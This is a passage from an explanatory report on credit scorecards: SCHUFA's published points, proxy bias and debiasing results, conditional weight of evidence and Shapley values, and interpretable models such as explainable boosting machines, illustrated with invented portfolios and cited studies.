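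SCHUFA has answered some of the objections. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is working on solutions for people who switch accounts. Huertas describes the 28-day rule as a response to the complaint that comparing offers lowered people's scores. Huertas also reports SCHUFA's position that tests by its corporate customers confirmed the new score's high predictive accuracy. SCHUFA also says that scores now improve faster with reliable payment, which may help young people. When one person asked for a review, however, SCHUFA replied only that the score was correct and could not change.

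Some people told the advice centres that they felt forced to choose contracts with the score in mind. As with the blank income field, such behaviour could make the criteria less informative. For example, an identity check earns 38 points in SCHUFA's table, but it would be a weaker sign of reliability if many people obtained one only for the points.

### Do people use a transparent model well?

Controlled experiments are better suited than complaints to showing how well people in general understand a model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight features. Some participants could see the weight of each feature, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction.

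Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected that information overload was the cause, because participants busy with the weights would pay less attention to whether an apartment was unusual.

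The result supports SCHUFA's decision to use few criteria, but it gives less support to the hope that seeing the points will help lenders' staff catch bad scores. SCHUFA's twelve criteria are also more than the eight in the experiment's harder version. Applicants differ from the participants because they know their own history and have a strong interest in checking it. An experiment with real credit records could test whether a points table makes it easier for them to find errors.

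### What an auditor can check in the table

An auditor with a points table can see exactly how the formula treats any hypothetical applicant. They can look for points that rise and fall in an odd order, compare the influence of different criteria and search for ways to gain points without reducing risk. Because the score is a plain sum, the points for one criterion don't depend on the others. In the SCHUFA table, for example, an extra year on the oldest card is worth the same to a person with five loans as to one with none.

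A published points table does not show how many people are in each bin or how many of them defaulted, so an auditor cannot judge from it how reliable the points are. In SCHUFA's credit card table, for example, an auditor would want to know whether people with a card under six months old default more often than people with no card, and whether the difference remains among people who match on the other criteria.

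The table also doesn't cover people without a score. SCHUFA doesn't calculate scores for minors, people with unsettled defaults or people about whom it has too little information. If recent immigrants often fall into the last group, an audit of scores alone will miss their main difficulty, which is having no score.

### Proxies for protected traits

Even when a model leaves out a trait, other features can act as proxies, or stand-ins, for it. German credit bureaus use personal data such as address, age and gender in their scores, according to vzbv's *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*. Neither age nor gender is among the twelve criteria of the new SCHUFA score. But if people can first get a credit card at 18, nobody under 33 can earn the full 81 points for card age. A 22-year-old complained to an advice centre that SCHUFA was treating the ordinary circumstances of youth as risk factors.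 For card age, readers can confirm from the points table alone that young people face a ceiling.

Applicants and auditors cannot tell from the points table alone whether the criterion measures anything besides youth. The invented portfolio below has 2,000 borrowers and two possible sets of default rates.

| Borrower's age | Oldest card | Borrowers | Default rate, case 1 | Default rate, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
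| Under 35 | Recent | 800 | 10% | 8.8% |
| Under 35 | Old | 200 | 10% | 5.2% |
| 35 and over | Recent | 200 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 35 and over | Old | 800 | 4% | 5.2% |

In both cases, the default rate is 8.8 per cent among borrowers with a recent card and 5.2 per cent among those with an old one. The two cases therefore have the same WoEs, −0.25 for a recent card and +0.32 for an old one, and the same points in a scorecard that uses only this feature. But in case 1 the card makes no difference once the borrower's age is known, and the scorecard simply penalises youth, whereas in case 2 the borrower's age makes no difference once the card is known. To distinguish the cases, an auditor must compare default rates across bins *within* each age group, which requires individual records that include age.

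Real features usually lie between the two cases. The same comparison is harder for ethnicity or religion because a lender may not record them.

US regulators have raised similar concerns about newer kinds of data. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, "We need to reduce the risk that AI reinforces biases in consumer lending." Two days later, PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that the central bank had warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. These records may also help people with no borrowing history get credit. A lender has to measure the benefit and the bias separately, since the same feature can bring both.

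### A simple model that disadvantaged a group

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) measured group differences in 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Within twelve months, 15.2 per cent of borrowers defaulted. The simplest model, a logistic regression that excluded sensitive attributes, had a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised subgroup that Alcarva defines by ethnic and socioeconomic background.

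The disparate-impact ratio is the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the comparison group. If a lender approves 60 per cent of the comparison group, a ratio of 0.67 means it approves about 40 per cent of the disadvantaged group. A common benchmark is 0.8, although US regulators have recently changed the role of disparate impact in credit law.

A low ratio could reflect a higher default rate in the subgroup. The equal-opportunity difference addresses this by comparing approval rates only among people who repay. Alcarva found a difference of −0.165, even though the model excluded the sensitive attributes. Creditworthy members of the subgroup were therefore 16.5 percentage points less likely to be approved than other creditworthy applicants.

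The neural network was more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.792 compared with 0.734, but its ratio was only 0.58. One likely reason is that a flexible model can combine several weak proxies into a strong one. Alcarva also tested ways to reduce the disparity, so the choice was not simply between a fair scorecard and an accurate network.

Reweighing changes how much each training record counts, so that group membership and repayment are unrelated in the weighted data. Each record gets the weight

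(share of borrowers in the group × share of borrowers with the outcome) / share of borrowers with both

Suppose 200 of 1,000 borrowers belong to a group and 60 of them default, while 80 of the other 800 default. Overall, 14 per cent default. Reweighing counts each group member who defaulted as 0.47 of a record and each who did not as 1.23, which lowers the group's weighted default rate from 30 to 14 per cent. It also raises the rate among the other borrowers from 10 to 14 per cent. Inferring who belongs to the group therefore does not help a model trained on these weighted records predict default.

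In Alcarva's data, reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUROC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing, which trains the scoring model against a second model that predicts group membership from the first model's output, reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUROC of 0.765. The debiased model was more accurate than the plain logistic regression and much closer to equal approval rates. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume.

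The evidence is limited to one lender and one subgroup, and the logistic regression's Brier score was 0.162. If the test records had the same default rate as the full data, a model that gave everyone a 15.2 per cent chance of default would have scored better, at 0.129. The predicted probabilities must then have been well off, perhaps because training gave defaults extra weight. Approval rates, and therefore the ratios, depend on the lender's cut-off, so the ratios could be different in use. Reweighing can also introduce errors that AUROC does not measure. If the difference in default rates between groups is real and the features partly reveal group membership, the model will underestimate risk in one group and overestimate it in the other.

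These methods need data on group membership during training, even if the finished model never uses it. A reweighted scorecard would also look like any other points table, so an auditor could not tell from the points whether the developer had tried to reduce a disparity.

### Do wider bins treat groups more equally?

Sudjianto and Burakov propose measuring proxies with the information value (IV) formula, replacing goods and bads with members and non-members of a protected group. This group IV rises as a feature reveals more about membership. In their example, a feature has a group IV of 0.066 with a standard error of 0.0069, so the probability that the true value exceeds a limit of 0.05 is about 99 per cent. The same IV from a smaller sample would have a larger standard error and might justify only a request for more data.

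They also argue that coarse bins are an implicit safeguard, because a feature with fewer bins reveals less about who belongs to the group. The mathematics supports the claim about information, since merging bins can never raise IV, even when IV compares two demographic groups. But approval depends on where the merged bins fall relative to the lender's cut-off, so merging can still do harm.

In another invented example, 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B differ in how long they have lived at their address. In group A, 30 per cent have a short stay, 50 per cent a medium stay and 20 per cent a long stay. In group B, the shares are 20, 30 and 50 per cent. The default rates are the same in both groups, at 16 per cent for short stays, 9 per cent for medium stays and 4 per cent for long stays. The lender approves applicants in every bin with a default rate of at most 10 per cent.

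| Bins | Group IV | Approved in A | Approved in B | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, medium and long | 0.418 | 70% | 80% | 0.88 |
| Short and medium merged | 0.416 | 20% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Medium and long merged | 0.054 | 70% | 80% | 0.88 |

Merging the short and medium stays produces a bin with a default rate of 11.7 per cent, so the lender refuses everyone in it. The group IV falls slightly, but the disparate-impact ratio drops by more than half. Merging the medium and long stays removes most of the group IV but leaves every decision unchanged. A developer who picks bins for their low group IV could therefore make the disparate impact worse, or lower the group IV without changing the outcome for any applicant.

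Sudjianto and Burakov fixed the bins first and then fitted scorecards under a series of limits on the group IV of the final score, using 20,000 synthetic records. Narrowing the difference between groups slightly reduced predictive power only a little, but narrowing it further reduced predictive power a lot. Because the bins stayed fixed, the experiment does not test how bin width affects approvals. To learn how binning itself affects fairness, a researcher could take real applications, vary only the cut points and compare approval rates by group at the same overall approval rate.

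### Errors in the records

A correct points table can still produce a wrong score if the applicant's record is wrong. One person in vzbv's cases disputed SCHUFA's record of how long they had lived at their address. SCHUFA offered to correct the entry only if they supplied a registration certificate at their own expense, and it did not explain where the data came from. Another person wrote in early April to ask for information and a correction and had received no reply by early May.

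With published points, people can at least calculate how much an error lowers their score. If SCHUFA has no record of an identity check that a bank carried out, the person loses 38 points. If the file lacks a fifteen-year-old credit card and shows only a card from last month, the person loses 81. SCHUFA's free account shows the stored data beside the score, which helps applicants find such mistakes. According to Huertas, the data and scores there change at the start of each quarter, so a correction may take up to three months to appear.

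An auditor should not rely on applicants to report every error, because they have little reason to report mistakes in their favour. A card recorded as fifteen years old when it is really two would raise a score without prompting any complaint. To estimate the true error rate, the auditor would have to compare a random sample of records with the original contracts and address registrations.

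## What does weight of evidence mean when features interact?

A scorecard assigns the same points to a given feature value regardless of the rest of the record. The invented portfolio below shows how misleading this can be. In it, file age is the age of the borrower's oldest account.

| Utilisation | File age | Borrowers | Bads | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Old | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
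| Low | Young | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| High | Old | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| High | Young | 1,000 | 160 | 16% |

Young files and old files each account for 240 bads among 2,000 borrowers. Both bins therefore have a WoE of 0, the feature has an IV of 0, and a developer would drop it. Yet young files default twice as often as old files when utilisation is low, and a fifth less often when it is high. Moving the cut points or changing the slope would not help, because giving all young files the same points would be wrong for one half of the borrowers. The WoE of 0 is correct for the population as a whole, but not for borrowers whose utilisation is known.

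A developer who suspects this interaction can merge the two features into one with four bins. With 20 features there are 190 possible pairs, not counting combinations of three or more. Boosted trees find such combinations automatically, but it is then hard to say how much one feature contributed to one applicant's score.

### Evidence given the rest of the record

Sudjianto and Burakov answer this with conditional weight of evidence, which compares two assessments of the same applicant:

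conditional WoE = log odds of default given the whole record − log odds of default given the record without the feature

By Bayes' theorem, the conditional WoE is, as in a scorecard, the logarithm of the probability of the applicant's value among bads divided by its probability among goods. Here, both groups include only people with the same remaining record as the applicant. The sign is reversed from the points tables, so a positive conditional WoE means added risk.

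Suppose an applicant's risk of default is 10 per cent based on everything in their record except revolving credit, such as credit cards, and 20 per cent when revolving credit is included. The odds of default rise from 0.111 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25, so the conditional WoE of revolving credit is ln 2.25 = 0.81. That equals 23 points on the scale of Poretschkin and Naeven's scorecards.

In the invented portfolio, the conditional WoE of the young-file bin is positive among borrowers with low utilisation and negative among those with high utilisation. In the low-utilisation group, 6 per cent of all borrowers default, compared with 8 per cent of those with young files, which gives a WoE of +0.31. In the high-utilisation group, the corresponding rates are 18 and 16 per cent, which gives −0.14.

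Leaving out revolving credit means averaging over all the balances and limits found among people whose records otherwise match, not setting the balance to zero. This average is the lower figure in the example, 10 per cent. The result also depends on how the analyst groups the fields. Utilisation is balance divided by limit, so it would add no information if the other two stayed in the record. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore remove all three as one block.

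The same comparison was used elsewhere before it reached credit scoring. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, used it to find which patches of a photograph counted for or against a neural network's answer. They called it weight of evidence and took it from a 2008 paper by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) groups it with many other methods that explain a prediction by removing features.

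A single printed WoE table can still give each applicant's evidence exactly in one case, when features neither overlap nor interact. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023), in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, worked out the comparison for a model that assumes features are independent among the goods and among the bads. The rest of the record then cancels, leaving the ordinary WoE of the bin times a fixed weight for the feature. Good's weights add under the same condition.

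### Why the values need not add up

The points in a scorecard add up to the score by design, but conditional WoEs don't necessarily add up in the same way. Sudjianto and Burakov prove with two small examples that the sum of conditional WoEs can be too low or too high.

The conditional WoEs of individual features can add up to less than the WoE of the whole record. Suppose two credit bureaus report the same past default, which raises an applicant's risk from the population's 10 per cent to 20 per cent. The whole record has a WoE of 0.81. If the lender deletes either report, the other still shows the default and the risk stays at 20 per cent. Each report therefore has a conditional WoE of ln 1 = 0, and the two values add up to 0.

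For a case where the sum is too high, suppose half of all applicants earn in euros and half in francs, and half borrow in each currency, regardless of which they earn. When the currencies match, 5 per cent default, and when they differ, 15 per cent do. Knowing only one of the two currencies leaves the estimated risk at the average of 10 per cent. For an applicant with a mismatch, learning the other currency raises the estimate to 15 per cent, so each feature has a conditional WoE of 0.46 given the other. The two features together also have a WoE of 0.46, because they raise the estimate by the same amount, so the sum of the conditional values is twice the true total.

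Weighing each feature given the ones before it, as Good's general rule requires, makes the total come out right. The shares then depend on the order. Whichever bureau report comes first gets 0.81 and the other gets 0. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over all orders:

Shapley value = average over all orders of (log odds of default just after learning the feature − log odds just before)

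The differences in any one order add up to the total evidence, so their averages over all orders do too. Each bureau report receives 0.41 and each currency 0.23. Computing these averages requires a reduced model for every selection of blocks except the empty and full ones, which means 62 models for six blocks and more than a million for 20.

It is debatable whether Shapley values are worth the extra computation. *Feature Importance* (2023) compares them with simply leaving one feature out, and concludes that they take far more computation and "have little to offer beyond" the simpler measure. An equal split also hides why the evidence was shared. The bureau reports are interchangeable and the currencies are useless apart, yet the evidence from each pair is split in half. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) instead splits a feature's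 importance into a part that is its own, a part that other features duplicate, and a part that appears only in combination with other features. However, it measures importance across a population, not the evidence about one applicant.

### Averaging probabilities or log odds

To work out the risk without a feature, an analyst must average the probability of default over the values the feature might have had, then convert that average to log odds. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of a group in which half the people have log odds of default of 0 and half have 4. Their default probabilities are 50 and 98.2 per cent, so the group's default rate is 74.1 per cent, which corresponds to log odds of 1.05. Averaging the log odds directly gives 2, which overstates the default rate as 88.1 per cent.

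Averaging probabilities and averaging log odds also give different results at ordinary levels of risk. Suppose an applicant has a 30 per cent chance of default, and that among people with the same record apart from the feature being assessed, half have a 30 per cent chance and half have a 2 per cent chance. The average is 16 per cent, so the conditional WoE is 0.81. An analyst who averages log odds instead gets 1.52.

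Shapley values computed on a model's log-odds output average in this second way. They can still be a correct account of how the model's score arises, but they do not measure how much a feature reveals about default. The two agree if the model's probabilities are true, the analyst fills in missing features as they occur among similar people, and the averaging uses probabilities.

### Conditional information value

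Replacing WoE with conditional WoE in the definition of IV, and allowing for the reversed sign, gives

conditional IV = average conditional WoE over the bads − average conditional WoE over the goods

Conditional IV is never negative, and it is zero only if the feature adds no information about default once the rest of the record is known. In the invented portfolio, file age has an ordinary IV of 0 and a conditional IV of 0.063, not far below the ordinary IV of 0.072 for income in the Give Me Some Credit data. A developer who screens features by ordinary IV would miss file age's predictive value.

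Conditional IVs need not sum to the IV of the whole record either, but IVs computed from Shapley values instead of conditional WoEs do.

### Three ways to estimate it

We usually can't directly measure the default rate of people who match an applicant in every other respect, because there are too few of them. Sudjianto and Burakov compare three ways of estimating it.

The most direct method is to train one model on the full record and another on the record without the block of features, then subtract the second model's log odds from the first's. Both models learn from actual defaults, but each makes different errors, so their log odds can differ even when the block adds no information about default.

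The second method also trains a reduced model, but its target is the full model's predicted probability instead of the outcome. This removes much of the noise. Among ten people with a 10 per cent risk, none, one or three might default, whereas the full model's predictions for them would all be close to 0.1. The method depends on the full model being accurate, since the reduced model learns about default only from those predictions.

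The approach closest to the scorecard uses local class frequencies. The analyst sorts the block's values into a few bins and weights each past borrower by similarity to the applicant in the remaining blocks. Similarity is the share of trees, in an ensemble trained without the block, that put both people in the same final group. The analyst then computes the bin's WoE from the weighted counts and, where similar borrowers are scarce, pulls it towards the bin's WoE in the whole population. An extremely strong pull gives the ordinary scorecard value.

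### A simulation with known answers

Sudjianto and Burakov simulated a population of borrowers so that they could measure the errors against known true values. Three hidden traits (financial stress, maturity of credit history and appetite for new credit) generate six blocks of features, and a formula that includes interactions sets each borrower's risk. They drew five separate sets of 300,000 records, with a default rate of 8.7 per cent, and used different records for training, calibration, estimation and testing.

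The table gives root-mean-square errors in log-odds units. "True size" is the error from assuming that the block adds no evidence for any applicant. The last three columns use a slightly different target, the evidence from the applicant's bin instead of the exact value.

| Block | True size | Separate models | Regression on full model | True size, binned | Ordinary WoE | Local frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
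| Revolving credit | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Late payments | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| File age | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Credit seeking | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Instalment loans | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Public records | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

For four of the six blocks, ordinary WoE is a worse guide to an individual's evidence than assuming there is none. In a typical case, utilisation below 20 per cent has a WoE of −1.71 in the population, but the true conditional value averages only −0.49 for such applicants with established files, because a clean payment record already suggests that they are not under stress. A baseline with slopes would have been somewhat fairer, since scorecards shrink each WoE with a slope before using it.

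For every block, regression on the full model's probabilities has smaller errors than separate models, partly because the full and reduced models tend to be wrong in the same direction for the same people, so much of their error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For instalment loans, the mean squared error is 0.048 for the full model and 0.041 for the reduced model, both far larger than the evidence being measured, but only 0.009 for the difference between them. Even so, the resulting estimate is barely better than assuming the evidence is zero, and the other two methods do worse than that assumption.

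Local frequencies need a lot of data. Cutting the estimation sample in one of the sets from 100,000 records to 2,500 raised the error for revolving credit from 0.22 to 0.62. All these errors also come from a favourable setting, because the full model ranked borrowers almost as well as the true formula did. The simulation does not test how well the regression method works with a poor model.

File age provides the clearest case of a change of direction. The researchers wrote the formula so that a younger file raises risk when utilisation is below about 18 per cent and lowers it above that. These are the average values for applicants who use more than half of their limits:

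| File age | True conditional WoE | Regression on full model | Ordinary WoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 48 months | −0.45 | −0.41 | +0.08 |
| 48 months and over | +0.25 | +0.23 | 0.00 |

Where file age mattered appreciably, ordinary WoE had the right sign for only 28 per cent of applicants. The researchers built the reversal into the data, so this result shows that the method can recover a reversal that exists, but not that real borrowers with young files are safer.

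When the researchers deleted the direct effect of instalment loans from the formula, the loans' conditional WoE became exactly zero, but their average Shapley value among declined applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116. Most of the Shapley value had come from the tendency of people under financial stress to owe more on such loans. Conditional WoE is the value to use when deciding whether to collect the loan data at all, and it is zero here if the other blocks are already on file. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing the total.

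Past refusals also distort the values. In a further test, an earlier lending policy had approved 69 per cent of the applicants and turned away many with high utilisation or late payments. Approved people who otherwise resemble a risky applicant therefore have unusually good revolving credit and unusually few defaults, so the applicant's own revolving credit looks worse by comparison. For applicants whom the current model would decline, this raised the conditional WoE by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for late payments. Both increases exceed the average true values for declined applicants, 0.19 and 0.47.

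### Real credit records

Sudjianto and Burakov also applied the method to data on home equity lines of credit (HELOC) that the scoring company FICO released for a competition. They removed records without bureau information, which left 9,443, about half of them bads. They split the remaining records at random ten times, and their models reached AUROCs from 0.782 to 0.807. The next table compares the known information values in the simulation with the estimates for HELOC.

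| Block | Simulation: ordinary IV | Conditional IV | Shapley IV | HELOC: ordinary IV | Conditional IV | Shapley IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolving credit | 1.43 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Late payments | 1.51 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| File age | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Credit seeking | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Instalment loans | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
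| Public records | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 | | | |
| Number and mix of accounts | | | | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Sum | 4.56 | 1.43 | 2.51 | 1.83 | 1.02 | 1.32 |

The Shapley column adds up to the information in the whole record. In the simulation, the ordinary IVs add up to almost twice that, because four of the blocks partly measure the same financial stress. The overlap is smaller in the HELOC data, where the ordinary IVs add up to about 40 per cent more than the total. The number and mix of accounts would count as a medium-strength feature on Siddiqi's scale, but they add almost no information to the other five blocks.

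HELOC has no true values to compare against, so the researchers could only check whether their methods agreed. Estimates from separate models correlated with those from the regression at 0.87 for revolving credit and 0.84 for late payments, but only 0.50 for the number and mix of accounts and 0.35 for instalment loans. Even the high correlations are weak support for the estimates, because both methods start from the same full model. Local frequencies, with only about 2,360 records to count, agreed with the regression far less, and hardly at all for instalment loans.

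### Weight of evidence as a general way to explain models

Researchers have also proposed using Good's measure to explain classifiers of every kind. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* argues for this with an example from breast cancer diagnosis. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) then developed the idea into a full method in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*. They argue that WoE suits the way people explain things, which is by contrast (why it is flu and not a cold) and in steps. For a patient with flu, their program might first show the evidence for a viral over a bacterial disease, and then the evidence for flu over other viral diseases.

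The method has the same difficulty with interactions. It adds evidence by Good's rule in one chosen order, so a feature's weight of evidence can depend on its place in that order. When the conditional probabilities are too hard to estimate, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues treat the features as independent within each class, which removes interactions from the explanation.

In a user study, ten machine-learning practitioners used a tool based on the method to examine a model that sorts news articles into six categories. Seven of them struggled with prior probabilities, the starting point to which WoE is added, even after a tutorial of about 40 minutes. Two gave wrong answers because they confused a negative WoE with a negative feature value. Most still answered the main questions correctly. Loan applicants, who usually have less training, would probably struggle with prior probabilities too.

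In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues ran a larger test in which 302 people judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. One group saw the model's recommendation and the WoE behind it. The second saw the WoE for the recommended answer, but not the answer itself. The third saw the evidence for and against all three answers, without a recommendation.

| Measure | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence for one hidden answer | Evidence for all answers |
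|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

Le and colleagues conclude that showing people evidence for every option improves decisions, and in their experiment it did, slightly. But they chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours people who distrust the model. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, those who saw a recommendation would be right at least 74 per cent of the time, and those who saw all the evidence at most 73 per cent. The Brier scores are also poor in absolute terms, since a person who always stated 50 per cent confidence would score 0.25.

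Their model treated the features of a house as independent within each price band, and participants could not tell where this assumption failed. For one expensive house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and every participant chose that price. The researchers call this deceptive evidence.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant benefit. Participants estimated whether people earned more than the median income and could choose to open lists of evidence for and against. Few engaged with the lists in any depth. Kornowicz's evidence came from Shapley values of a logistic regression rather than WoE, and Le and colleagues displayed their evidence automatically, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

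*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) later extended the idea to images, with a demonstration that shows the evidence for and against several skin cancer diagnoses. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, use WoE to test other explanations. They took the hypothesis that sex and ticket class decided who survived the Titanic, and checked how often SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values, picked those two features for individual passengers. It did so for 23 of 50. One general account of what matters can thus be wrong for about half the cases, much as one WoE per bin can. Conti and colleagues add that, as far as they know, few works on explaining AI have used WoE.

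### What a printed table can no longer hold

Poretschkin and Naeven's hand-built scorecard fits in 22 rows, one for each bin of its six features. Conditional WoE depends on the whole record, so a table of it would need a row for each of the 1,440 possible combinations of those bins, with six values per row. The 105,000 training records would give each row an average of 73 borrowers, 5 of them bads. That is too few to estimate a default rate reliably, and many rows would be empty, so the values have to come from a model.

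An ordinary WoE is calculated from counts, so two people with the same records and bins will get the same figure, and either can check it with a calculator. A conditional WoE also depends on the model, the grouping of features into blocks, and the method for estimating the risk without a block. Even with 100,000 training records and an accurate full model, the best method in the simulation had a typical error of 0.17 for revolving credit, or about 5 points on the scale used above. Retraining the model can change an applicant's values even if the applicant's record hasn't changed.

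Conditional WoE measures what a feature indicates about default, so it also does not explain the lender's decision. The reasons for a refusal concern the applicant's score and depend on which approved applicants the lender uses for comparison. An applicant given a conditional WoE of 0.81 for revolving credit can confirm that it matches a rise in default risk from 10 to 20 per cent. To check those percentages, an auditor would need the lender's model, the reduced model and the records behind both.

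## Can a binned scorecard be the transparent part of a learned scoring system?

A printed table cannot hold evidence that depends on the whole record. A lender who wants both a readable table and the flexibility of boosted trees has to combine the two, and four arrangements are common.

| Arrangement | What produces the score | What an auditor can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Binned inputs | A learned model that receives bins instead of raw values | Which applicants the model must treat alike |
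| Glass-box model | An additive model or a short points table | Every step from the record to the score |
| Scorecard plus correction | A scorecard and a learned model, added together | The scorecard's points and the size of each correction |
| Surrogate | The learned model alone | How closely a separate scorecard imitates the model |

### Bins as inputs to a learned model

The lender bins each feature, replaces the raw value with the bin's number or its WoE, and trains boosted trees or a neural network on the result. Applicants who fall in the same bin for every feature then receive the same score.

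An auditor can check every combination of bins if there are few enough of them. Poretschkin and Naeven's hand-built scorecard has 1,440 possible combinations. If boosted trees used the same bins, an auditor with access to the trees could score all 1,440 and find every case in which paying later helps the applicant. Twenty features with five bins each have about 95 trillion combinations, which is too many to score.

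Readable inputs do not make the later layers readable. In the last section's invented portfolio, a young file raises the default rate when utilisation is low and lowers it when utilisation is high. Boosted trees can learn this reversal from bin numbers, but a list of the bins would not show it. The trees could not learn it from WoE inputs, because both file-age bins have a WoE of 0 and every borrower would therefore have the same value for file age.

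Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, kept a layered model readable by restricting each layer. Using FICO's HELOC data, they cut features into one-sided bins. For an external credit rating, a value below 64 adds 0.782 to the risk total, below 71 adds 0.748, below 76 adds 0.595 and below 81 adds 0.768. Everyone with a known rating also gets −1.094. A person rated 33 meets all four conditions and totals 1.799, while a person rated 78 meets only the last and totals −0.326. The four additions cannot be negative, so a lower rating cannot reduce the total.

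The model sums these values within groups of related features, converts each group's total into a risk between 0 and 1, and combines these risks using non-negative weights. A lender can explain a refusal by naming the group that contributed most to it, then the most important features within that group. Chen and colleagues suggest that carefully designed models of this kind may be no less accurate than more complex, opaque ones.

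### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine starts with the same log odds for everyone. It fits a small tree to the remaining errors using one feature, adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the prediction, and moves on to the next feature. After the last feature it starts again, for up to ten thousand rounds. Adding up all the trees for each feature gives one curve per feature:

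log odds of default = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Adding only a small fraction of each tree's output keeps the order of the features from mattering much. Suppose someone enters income twice and the program adds 1 per cent of each tree's output. The first copy ends up with 50.3 per cent of the effect and the second with 49.7. If the program added the full output, the first copy would end up with the whole effect.

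The trees in an explainable boosting machine give constant values between cut points, so each curve is a staircase that a lender could print as a scorecard with many narrow bins. The machine learns every step while accounting for the other features, whereas in a WoE scorecard each feature's pattern of points comes from that feature alone and the regression can only rescale it.

The program can also add a table for a pair of features. A four-cell table would capture the file-age reversal exactly. On Lending Club loans, *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* reports AUROCs of 0.674 for the explainable boosting machine, 0.669 for boosted trees and 0.665 for logistic regression, all with the full set of features. Adding as many as nine pair tables improved the F1 score, a measure of how well a model identifies bads, by at most 0.4 per cent.

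One of the pair tables looked wrong to the researchers because it assigned higher risk to high earners with small loans than to low earners with large ones. But a pair table only corrects the separate curves for income and loan size, so an auditor has to add all three contributions before judging the result. If the curves contribute −0.5 and −0.3 and the pair table contributes +0.2, the total is −0.6, which is still low risk.

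Penalised logistic tree regression is closer to the usual scorecard. It turns the branches of tiny trees into yes-or-no features, such as "income below 3,000 and utilisation above 60 per cent", and uses them in a logistic regression that penalises large coefficients. It was less accurate than the explainable boosting machine on the Lending Club loans.

According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small data sets. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model with interactions on many tabular data sets. It ranked in the top third of the methods compared. Its additive structure helped when the test records differed from the training records,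 as often happens in lending because borrowers change over time.

A cut point can be easy to read without being meaningful. *FlagGAM* (2026), which builds an additive model from simple rules, warns that learned rules may reflect bias or how the data were sampled, and cautions against treating them as causal thresholds without further checks.

### Sparse scorecards with whole-number points

A lender may want a scorecard short enough to use without a computer. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) notes that people have used such scores for nearly a century, but have often built them ad hoc. Supersparse linear integer models search for the best points directly. In slightly simplified form, *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the quantity to minimise as

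share of records misclassified + λ × number of features used

where all points must be whole numbers within a fixed range. A larger λ produces a shorter table.

This objective does not suit most credit data. Classifying a group as bad reduces the number of errors only if more than half of its members default. In the Give Me Some Credit data, where 6.7 per cent default, the search might return an empty table. RiskSLIM, the method in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, avoids this problem by evaluating predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no classifications.

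Rounding coefficients to whole numbers can also distort a scorecard. Coefficients of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.4 round to 0, 1 and 1, which removes one feature and makes the other two equal. Multiplying by 5 first gives 2, 3 and 7, and dividing the total by 5 restores the scale. The factor of 28.9 in Poretschkin and Naeven's scorecards has the same effect. *FasterRisk* (2022) reports higher AUROCs than RiskSLIM on six data sets and attributes the difference to such multipliers. RiskSLIM's AUROCs were still lower when its time limit was raised from 15 minutes per problem to an hour.

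### A scorecard plus a learned correction

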